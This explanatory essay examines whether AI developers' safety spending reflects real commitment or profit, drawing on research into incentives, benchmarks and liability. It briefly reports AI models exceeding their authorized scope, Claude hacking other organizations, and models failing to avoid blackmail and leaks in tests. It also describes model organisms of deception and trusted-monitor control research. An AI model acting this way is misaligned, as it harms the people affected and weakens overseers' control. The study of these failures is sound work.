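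### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

A profit-seeking company would find this reason persuasive too, because an agent that exceeds its authority can delete a customer's files or send money to the wrong place. Suppose the new model would have earned OpenAI $300 million more than its predecessor in its first quarter, but with a one in ten chance of an accident that cost the company $4 billion in lost contracts and damages. The expected loss would have been $400 million, so OpenAI would have been better off waiting.

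OpenAI also had other models to sell. It had released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, only a few weeks earlier, in September, and reportedly had a substitute in GPT-6.1 Sol. If Sol brought in four fifths of the expected extra $300 million, shelving Astra cost OpenAI only $60 million.

Publicity explains little of OpenAI's decision, since the public learned of it from a newspaper report. The decision may have helped to repair trust after the summer's incidents, but OpenAI had enough reason to make it anyway, because the product wasn't ready and a substitute was available. Shelving a model that obeyed customers perfectly and endangered only other people would have been better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

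### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The model's logic also applies to public promises to pause training, which are meant to limit what a developer can do later. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

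Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but nonbinding. It also reclassified some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* sets out Anthropic's reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy adds that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would lead the field. The research organization GovAI largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. It also warned that many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now loosen their commitments too.

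Kaplan's argument is consistent with a commitment to safety. In the units of the worked model, suppose a pause has a net cost of 60 and a good reputation is worth 30. If every developer pauses, a committed developer values the added safety at 90 and gains 60 overall. If it pauses alone, its competitors build the dangerous system anyway, so the added safety might be worth only 20 and the developer would lose 10. Both kinds of developer would therefore drop the promise if their competitors did not pause.

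Critics think Anthropic is giving in to money. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, thinks all the developers yield to their incentives and that Anthropic is the most striking case because it talked so much about safety. SaferAI, which grades developers on how they manage risk, had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when a revision of the pledge replaced numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later.

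*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic was worth more at each revision, from about $4 billion when it made the promise to $380 billion when it dropped it. Keeping the promise put little money at stake while the company was small, but much more as investors came to expect rapid growth. A profit-seeking developer would have dropped it at about the same time. But competition also became fiercer over those years, which is Kaplan's explanation for the change, so the timing does not show which motive was behind it.

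The aftermath shows more clearly how little the promise constrained Anthropic. In its first policy, the company had already reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them, and it raised $30 billion the same month it dropped the promise. If breaking a promise does a company so little harm, a profit-seeking developer can make one at little risk, and outsiders should have given this one less weight from the start.

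Amodei's promise on the day of the listing partly replaces the old one because, according to Hindustan Times, it covers "the training and deployment of AI systems". Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry joined in. That reading is compatible with the promise if Anthropic expects to become confident quickly. Amodei didn't name a test that a model would have to pass first, so an outsider would have trouble showing that the company had broken the promise.

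## Safety research that no customer buys

A developer that holds back a model can usually sell it later, but some of its safety research will never have a buyer. A bank doesn't pay to learn where a language model stores the idea of deception, or how people might supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves. A profit-seeking developer seems to have no reason to fund such work, so funding it should be good evidence of commitment to safety. Two studies from 2024 help identify this research. One examines what companies gain from each kind of safety research, and the other tests whether safety scores would have risen anyway as models became more capable.

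### Which research pays

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts them into eleven areas, two of which contain no papers, and assesses whether research in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. The last column summarizes these assessments.

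| Research area | Papers | Main return to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF and its successors) | 31 | more helpful products |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) | 19 | hiring; perhaps better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | sales for high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | compliance, and a say in how regulators test |
| Power-seeking | 3 | little; may make agents less useful |
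| Honesty | 3 | more reliable answers |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 2 | almost none soon |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | compliance with privacy law |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave) | 1 | little; possible liability |
| Safety among interacting AI systems | 0 | agents that cooperate better |
| Control (containing models that may be hostile) | 0 | wider use of risky models |

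Of the 80 papers, 50 are on human feedback, robustness and evaluations, which have the most obvious returns. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design.

Companies have little incentive to do some kinds of safety research, for different reasons. In model organisms research, scientists deliberately give a simple model a fault such as deceptiveness, then check whether safety training removes it. A company that has shown how its products might become dangerous is easier to sue for negligence, and a headline about a deceptive model could alarm the public. When several companies' systems interact badly, fault is hard to assign, so no company has much reason to prevent the problem. Developing systems that are safe by design could take many years, and those systems may at first be less capable than today's.

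Papers are a crude measure of spending because companies keep some results private. Delaney and colleagues think this is especially common for robustness, where publishing a defence may help attackers defeat it. They also left the companies' values out of the analysis because it was unclear how values would affect the choice of research. That omission helps outsiders who want to infer those values, since research the three incentives can't explain needs another explanation. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers and pioneered model organisms.

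The incentives have changed since 2024, most clearly for control. One control method has a weaker but trusted model check the stronger model's code for hidden flaws. None of the three companies had published a paper on control by July 2024. The monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI added after the break-ins of 2026 has given control a commercial use. Control research is therefore much weaker evidence of commitment now than it would have been in 2024.

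### Which safety scores rise on their own

Developers often report progress on safety as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether these scores measure safety or just general ability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They tested this in three steps.

1. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and rescaled every test to have the same average and spread.
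2. They found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. A model's capability score is its total on that combination. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

Spearman's correlation measures how closely the models' capability and safety rankings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For n models without ties, it is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order of capability, rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. Four of them differ by one place, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

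| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists attempts to get around refusals | −0.31 |
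| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the top four benchmarks in the table track capability at least as closely as an ordinary ability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability.

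A developer can raise its TruthfulQA score by building a larger model to sell, without spending anything extra on safety. More capable models tend to be more sycophantic and to know more about weapons, so a developer that reduces either in a more capable model has probably worked to do so. Customers may still pay for that work. Resistance to prompt injection, for example, also takes deliberate effort, and it helps to sell agents. An outsider therefore needs both methods, one to tell whether an improvement came from greater capability alone and the other to tell whether it earned money.

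Safety scores and capability could also rise together without either causing the other, because companies that can afford the most capable models can also afford more safety training. Ren and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability among base models, which have not yet gone through chat training.

Later studies support the general finding but change some details. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to tests of capability than to other benchmarks for the same kind of safety. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues had found only weak links between capability and most measures of bias, but Desai and colleagues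 found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result developers report with a new model, behaves more like a measure of reasoning than of bias.

Refusals were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and capability explained neither very well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) also found that how strictly models refuse requests was nearly independent of what TruthfulQA measures. Across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, a single safety factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer does for other kinds of safety.

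The capability score itself has held up fairly well. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks, including tests of economically useful work. But the paper notes that separate abilities improving together would produce the same pattern.

Small samples and scoring rules can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks models to decide whether records of an agent's behavior are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models on the benchmark's main score. The correlation between how often models recognized safe records and their scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 for twenty. In a separate test, more capable models tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with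 a correlation of −0.44. Improving that behavior would probably take targeted work, though the result comes from only 21 models, all released in 2024 and 2025.

### What interpretability costs

Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability, which has no well-established benchmark. Anthropic says its interpretability team's mission is to understand how language models work internally, "as a foundation for AI safety and positive outcomes". Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers located concepts such as deception and unsafe code inside a language model and changed its behavior by strengthening or weakening them.

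Anthropic doesn't publish its interpretability team's budget, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If interpretability took 1% of that $5.93 billion, its computing would have cost $59 million, or about 0.4% of revenue. Salaries would add to the total.

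The true cost could be higher, because Anthropic told investors that it had too little computing to meet customer demand. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion, or nearly $7 in sales for every dollar spent. Moving $59 million of computing from customers to interpretability could have cost up to $400 million in sales. The loss was probably much smaller, since using that computing to serve more customers may have brought in less per dollar than the average, and Anthropic could have taken the computing from other research instead.

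The same figures make the filters that block help with weapons look cheaper. Running Claude took less than a fifth of revenue, even with free users included, while the earlier estimates assumed half. The filters should therefore cost a little over a third of those estimates.

Interpretability research does have some benefits for developers. A developer that can see why a model invents facts may be able to fix the fault sooner, and a better understanding of its models could help it design the next one. Some governments are considering rules that would require companies to explain automated decisions, and a developer that is ahead in interpretability would find these easier to follow. But Delaney and colleagues note that progress in interpretability might encourage governments to pass rules that companies would rather avoid.

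These benefits are real but hard to predict, and all three companies could have pursued them. Anthropic's larger share of the papers suggests that it either valued the research for safety's sake or expected more commercial benefit from it. It may also have hired more people who already worked on the subject. Its interpretability research is therefore moderately good evidence of commitment to safety, and better evidence for the early years than for today, when Anthropic can afford far more research.

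In his reply to Calvin, as Zvi summarizes it, Amodei listed costly decisions that included the delay of Mythos, the biological filters, the dispute with the Pentagon and the refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He also listed Anthropic's long public reports, but not interpretability or alignment research. Perhaps he thought the research cost little compared with lost sales, or that it earned back enough of its cost.

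### Deceptive models and systems not yet built

Businesses now have some reason to care whether an agent deceives them, so ordinary tests for deception bring a return. Deliberately building a deceptive model, a kind of "model organism", is harder to justify commercially. The models can be small, so the computing may be cheap, but the company takes on a legal risk and gains little it can sell. Building them is therefore good evidence of commitment relative to the money spent. But the sums are probably small enough that a profit-seeking developer could also fund a little of this work to please its researchers.

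Other research concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Davis reports that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to align superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Research towards such a plan seems remote from any product.

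Some of this research is closer to commercial use than it looks. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge, and it includes the AI debates that Christiano mentioned. If Anthropic does plan to have AI systems improve their successors, as Mowshowitz thinks, it will have to catch mistakes that its own staff might miss, or it will waste computing power on them. A profit-seeking developer with that plan would pay for scalable oversight too. But Ren and colleagues found that two datasets common in this research mostly measure general ability, and they argue that researchers often present ordinary improvements in capability as scalable oversight.

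Safety by design is much harder to explain by profit. Suppose a programme costs $100 million today and has a one in twenty chance of saving the developer $3 billion in ten years. If investors want a 15% annual return, that $3 billion is worth about $742 million today, and a one in twenty chance of it is worth only about $37 million. The saving would also give the developer an advantage only if it kept the result from its rivals. Paying for such a programme anyway would be good evidence of a company's commitment to safety, but Delaney and colleagues found only two papers in this area.

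### Grants to outsiders and results shared with rivals

Developers also pay for research outside the company, which can be a cheap way to get ideas. For example, Google DeepMind ran a competition for new unlearning methods that drew entries from more than a thousand teams. The competition had an obvious commercial use, because unlearning also helps companies obey privacy law.

Grants are better evidence of a company's motives when the results could embarrass the company that pays for them. Sanmi Koyejo, one of Desai's coauthors at Stanford, acknowledges support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and their study criticizes a bias score that developers often advertise. The acknowledgement gives no amounts and doesn't tie the money to this study. Desai did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, and companies that support outside research can also meet possible recruits this way.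 Delaney and colleagues warn of a conflict of interest when developers pay outsiders to design safety tests, because developers may prefer to work with people who design easy ones.

Amodei's list also included a recent contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. If this means 5% of the company, it was worth about $100 billion when the shares began trading, far more than any plausible grant programme. But such a fund can support many things other than safety research, and a gift that large also earns goodwill from the public and the government.

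Companies share some of their results with everyone, including rivals. In March 2026, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, which publishes information from across the company for other researchers and the public (Anthropic, 2026). Publishing this information may bring Anthropic publicity and influence over policy.

Sharing research that no customer buys costs a developer little, because rivals can't use it to win sales. Giving away a better defence against prompt injection would cost far more. If that defence earned the developer $50 million a year in extra contracts and rivals could copy it within months of publication, publishing it would sacrifice most of that money. A developer's willingness to share safety methods that its customers value is therefore better evidence of its motives than a long list of interpretability papers.

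### Disclosures that embarrass the company

Developers sometimes publish information that makes them look bad. When Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological filters, it also acknowledged concerns about similar gaps elsewhere, according to Webull.

A profit-seeking developer would sometimes disclose a failure too, because others may find it first. Suppose disclosing a failure would do 10 units of damage to the developer's reputation, and being caught hiding it would do 40. The developer does better to disclose if the chance of being caught is above one in four. A failure that thousands of customers have noticed easily meets that test, and so does one that investors could sue over. Disclosing the gap in the filters is better evidence of commitment, since no outsider seems to have noticed it.

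A developer can be honest about what happened in a failure and still favor the explanation that suits its business. Calvin criticized Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that a faulty test setup, rather than the model's goals, best explained the incidents in which Claude hacked other organizations. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

### The welfare of Claude

Anthropic also works to protect its models from possible suffering. In the run-up to its share offering, the company announced that its usage policy would prohibit sustained cruelty to Claude from November 2026. The rule covers only extreme and repeated abuse. In *Anthropic has bigger problems than Claude's feelings*, the columnist Parmy Olson argues that the company's obsession with its chatbot's well-being distracts from cybersecurity and proper limits on AI.

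The rule probably costs very little. If it drove away 1,000 subscribers who each paid $20 a month, Anthropic would lose $240,000 a year. It might also save money, because people who abuse a chatbot for hours use a lot of computing power. The rule brought publicity and may appeal to recruits who think that AI systems could have feelings. But it could also put off investors who find the idea strange, so publicity alone is not a very convincing motive.

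Even if Anthropic adopted the measure sincerely, it is weak evidence about safety, because the company could care a great deal about whether Claude suffers and still take large risks with the people Claude might harm.

### Researchers who come for the research

Research that no customer buys probably brings its largest commercial return through hiring. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to attract talented people, and they think good interpretability papers impress technical recruits far more than they impress customers. Someone who shares Hubinger's fears may refuse to work for a developer that does nothing to address them, whatever the salary.

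When a researcher works only on research that no customer buys, their salary is part of the cost of that research. Jan Leike, for example, co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. After OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, he announced that he would continue the work at Anthropic. Anthropic gained a well-known researcher, but it also had to pay for his research. Hiring him increases Anthropic's profit only if he attracts other people to commercial work or if his methods help with products.

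The return therefore comes mostly from staff who want the research to exist but spend at least some of their time on something that sells. Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year, and 100 engineers who train commercial models each accept $300,000 less because they can work near it. The company saves $30 million. If the programme's researchers also save $15 million by finding faults in products, the net cost is $55 million. If each unit in the worked model is worth $1 million, a good reputation is worth at most $30 million, so only a committed developer would fund the programme.

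If 200 engineers accepted the lower pay, the saving would double to $60 million and the net cost would be $25 million. About 9% of profit-seeking developers would then also fund the programme. Nobody has published the real figures, and the result depends heavily on them.

These savings should include only those from engineers who would accept lower pay whatever they thought of the developer's motives, because they enjoy the research or want to learn from it. Other engineers join because they believe the developer is committed to safety. The model already includes them in the reputational return, so counting them again would make the research seem cheaper than it is.

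Staff can also affect which research a company funds. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes valued employees who bargain for safety, for instance by threatening to quit. If they understand the risks, they will ask for the measures that reduce danger most for a given cost. If they have thought less carefully, managers can fund whatever calms them most cheaply. Either way, a profit-seeking developer may spend heavily on safety to keep staff it needs.

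Employees are harder to fool than the public because they can see how much computing a safety team gets and whether its findings ever delay a release. A developer that funded safety research only to attract employees would have more reason to pay for visible things, such as published papers and well-known researchers, than to give up scarce computing. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to alignment in 2023, but the states now suing the company say it did not keep that promise.

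## Whether motive matters if safety sells

The states suing OpenAI over its computing pledge care about what the company did, and its motives hardly matter to their case. One could take the same attitude to safety spending. If safety is profitable, companies that want only profit will supply it, and nobody has to know what their executives care about. Airline passengers don't need to know whether the owners care about them, because they can rely on inspectors and on the fact that a crash is very bad for business.

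On this view, it is good news that so much safety work pays for itself, and looking for sacrifices is a waste of time.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's executives make a more ambitious version of this argument, which they call a race to the top. A developer that cares about safety tries something new and finds that customers like it, or at least that it doesn't hurt sales. Competitors then copy it to avoid losing business, whatever their own motives, so one careful company can raise the standard for a whole industry.

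In the worked model, a measure costs 100 and all hundred developers expect it to return 60. Only the thirty committed developers buy it. If it turns out to return 105, the seventy profit-seekers buy it too. Motive still mattered at first, because the committed developers paid to try the measure when everyone expected it to lose money.

Resistance to prompt injection is the best example, since Google caught up within about a year after Anthropic advertised its lead. Written safety policies also spread, and even Meta, which at first had none, later committed to publishing one.

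Safety measures that reduce sales have fared worse. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule by offering zero retention, and some competitors advertise that their models are more permissive than Claude. Developers can also copy a competitor's weaker standards, as GovAI feared they would when Anthropic loosened its safety policy.

Rivals seem to copy mostly the safety measures that customers want and can check. In a race to the top, a developer can show that a safety measure has a commercial return, and may create that return by teaching customers what to ask for. The race does much less for measures that protect people who aren't customers.

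### How much safety profit-seekers would supply

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which everyone cares only about profit. The model has one AI developer, called the provider, and several competing firms that build products on its system. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version of the model, the provider loses no reputation and isn't liable.

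The companies make their choices in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

Leaving out fees, an agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the provider used and k is the amount the agency added. The cost with a perfectly trained model would be a, b reflects how expensive errors are, and β reflects how quickly more data reduces errors. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data helps a travel agency less than the agency's own data does.

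Each agency has a target for the total, k + n^ρ, and adds just enough data to reach it. If the provider does more, the agencies add less data, but the total never falls.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when they switch. The agencies therefore tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. With six agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.75 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas put each agency's target at twice the level that would maximize joint profit and about 9% above the best level for the market as a whole. The market-wide measure includes customers' gains from the service but not the direct harm that accidents do to them.

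This is a race to the top in which no agency is motivated by ideals. But each additional agency leaves the others with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety, so they lower their safety targets.

The provider, which corresponds to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, has weaker incentives. Its safety training helps every agency, but it pays for the training before it bargains over fees, and it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose better training would cost the provider $60 million and save ten agencies $10 million each. If the provider can claim half of each saving through higher fees, it collects only $50 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for it, but each bargains alone.

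With ρ at one half, a provider that captures half of the gains does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximize joint profit, as long as the agencies still add their own data. This assumes the provider charges a flat fee on top of its running costs. If it charges by usage, as developers usually do for API access, the figure falls to about an eighth in the market with six agencies.

If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's safety spending changes. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Tsoy thinks competition between providers mainly lowers the fees and leaves safety spending much as it was.

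The model is purely theoretical and leaves out catastrophes. It covers faults such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become rarer with more training data. For these faults the objection is largely right, since an agency that wants only profit has good reason to stop its chatbot from insulting people. But even here, the company that trains the underlying model has the weakest incentive to prevent them.

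### When speed pays better than safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain more generally when profit leads to responsible development. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. A market rewards safety if companies and customers both know how safe a product is and customers will pay more for a safer one. Where customers lack that knowledge, liability law and regulation can provide the incentive instead.

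AI doesn't meet these conditions well. Customers can't judge a complex neural network by inspecting it, and even its developer may not know when it will fail. Customers could wait and see which products cause accidents, but that is dangerous if the first serious accident is irreversible. Regulators have the same trouble measuring the risk, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another.

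Competition can weaken the incentives further. If the first company to build a system gains the most, each company has a reason to move resources from testing to speed, and every company that does so puts pressure on the rest to follow. Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. They also acknowledge that being first may not help much in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. In that case companies would have less reason to race.

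*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

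When the number of companies exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though the winner should expect to lose by reaching AGI. For example, suppose two companies are racing, and there is a 40% chance that AGI causes a catastrophe that costs each of them 200. Otherwise, the winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing. Reaching AGI is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 to the winner. But a company that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival, so it expects to lose 80. If it stays in with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 50. Both companies therefore race and expect to lose 50 each, although they would lose nothing if neither raced.

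The AGI developers want to beat their rivals just as much as Tsoy's travel agencies do. Competition for profit makes the agencies safer because safety wins them customers, but it makes the developers less safe because they win the prize by being faster.

Beliefs about a company's motives can affect whether its competitors slow down. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, if one company convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Anthropic's dropped pause pledge is a poor test of this, because the predicted slowdown depends on competitors believing the commitment, and Anthropic had always been free to revise its pledge. A company known for accepting losses for the sake of safety would probably convince competitors more easily. Even rivals that care only about profit would then benefit from outsiders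 knowing that company's motives.

### People who never bought anything

A market protects customers better than it protects bystanders. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A driver can refuse to buy a car with bad brakes, but a pedestrian it might hit has no say in the purchase. Future generations, who can't sue anyone, are in the same position, as is someone who loses their savings to a scam written with a chatbot.

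A profit-seeking developer protects such people only as far as courts, regulators or the public would penalize it for harming them. For some harms, nobody could impose a large enough penalty. If many companies' models each slightly reduce people's trust in what they read online, no court can easily hold any one company responsible.

### Losses larger than the developer can pay

Even when a court can identify the culprit, it can't collect more than the culprit owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the consequences. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, the same as if the damage had been $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

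Suppose an AI developer's model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that does $200 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $400 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $1 billion of expected harm a year, so it passes Learned Hand's test. Buying it would halve the developer's expected payment under strict liability and remove the payment under negligence law.

| Developer's assets | Expected saving per year, strict liability | Expected saving per year, negligence | Would a profit-seeker buy the safeguard? |
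|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | no |
| $60 billion | $300 million | $600 million | only under negligence law |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | yes |

Shavell proves the general result that negligence law leads to proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. Below some level of wealth, neither rule does. But under negligence law, victims have to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when only the developer knows how its safeguards work.

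A developer as valuable as Anthropic would bear the full loss from a $200 billion judgment. The problem is more serious for small developers, including those that give their models away, and for any developer whose model could do many trillions of dollars of harm. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses an exception in which injurers who can't pay full damages take too much care instead of too little, but this can't happen when care reduces only the size of accidents and not their likelihood.

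Insurance could cover losses that the developer can't, but a developer with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's first example, 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that the buyer would otherwise escape. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as they often do for drivers, or exclude companies with too few assets. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) compares the two. Compulsory insurance makes a company more careful if insurers can observe how careful it is, but less careful if they can't, in which case a minimum asset requirement may be better. Many insurers doubt that they can estimate AI risks yet, which is an argument for asset requirements for now, although no company has enough assets to pay for a global epidemic.

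### What motive predicts

When a safeguard has no adequate return, a developer's motives are a good guide to whether it will buy it. In the table, the profit-seeker with $20 billion skips the safeguard under either rule. Under strict liability, the safeguard would cost the developer a net $300 million and prevent $900 million of expected harm that it would never have to pay for. A committed developer of the same size would buy the safeguard if it weighted that harm at least a third as heavily as its own losses.

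Motive also matters when safety stops being profitable. Agents that respect their limits are easier to sell while buyers remember the break-ins of 2026. If buyers lost interest and the return on testing fell from 105 to 60 in the worked model, the seventy profit-seekers would stop testing and the thirty committed developers would continue. Customers could ignore which kind of developer they were buying from while testing was profitable. Afterwards they would need to know which developers still tested, and they couldn't tell from the earlier spending.

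Safety work can bring no return because nobody can see it, as with the unnoticed gap in Anthropic's weapons filters. Customers can't reward a developer for checking its filters if they can't tell whether it did, so they have to rely on audits or on the developer's own reasons for being careful.

### The case for ignoring motives

Some critics think the distinction between the two kinds of developer no longer applies at the frontier, because competition has made them all profit-maximizers. Training a leading model takes so much money and computing power that only investors and large technology companies can supply them, and they expect a return. A developer that gave up too much profit would lose its backers to a less scrupulous competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and he was back in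 charge within days.

On this view, unusual corporate structures and voluntary safety policies last only until they become expensive, and outsiders should treat the companies' policy staff as lobbyists. Governments should make safety profitable and stop trying to judge executives' sincerity. Even a company's request for regulation is weak evidence of sincerity. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that companies may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

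The critics are right about the direction of the pressure, but they probably exaggerate its strength. Investors funded OpenAI when it capped their profits, and Anthropic even though it is a public benefit corporation under its founders' control. A fast-growing company can also afford some costly decisions, such as refusing the Pentagon's terms. That freedom may shrink as growth slows or shareholders become less patient.

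Askell and colleagues also treat companies as profit-seeking for most of their analysis, but only as a worst case. They find the assumption implausible and warn that it can be self-fulfilling. The worked model shows one way this could happen. At a return of 80, fifteen of the seventy profit-seekers buy the safety measure for their reputation. If outsiders assumed every developer was a profit-seeker whatever it did, buying the measure would no longer improve anyone's reputation. Those fifteen would stop buying it, and the number of developers with the measure would fall from forty-five to thirty.

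Lawmakers should still plan for the worst case. A rule that makes a safeguard profitable works on both kinds of developer, whereas a rule that relies on goodwill fails with the developers most likely to skimp on safety. But getting the incentives right is harder than it sounds. In the Chicago model, giving every company more resources makes a catastrophe less likely if few companies are racing and more likely if many are.

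In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find a similar complication. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, so a higher price for computing reduces both. If the developers are identical, the higher price lowers the risk of disaster only when better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. When buyers insist on safe products, as they do with self-driving cars, the alignment tax may be small or even negative. A higher price would then make a disaster more likely, because developers would cut back on safety that required little or no sacrifice in performance.

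Differences between developers also matter if a government wants to support some and not others. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is hard to achieve, which is not quite the same as caring about it. They find that subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually reduces the overall risk, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. A large enough subsidy to any single developer also reduces the risk, because the others can no longer compete and the favored one is free to be careful. With a smaller budget, a government would have to judge how much more safety-conscious its chosen developer is than the rest.
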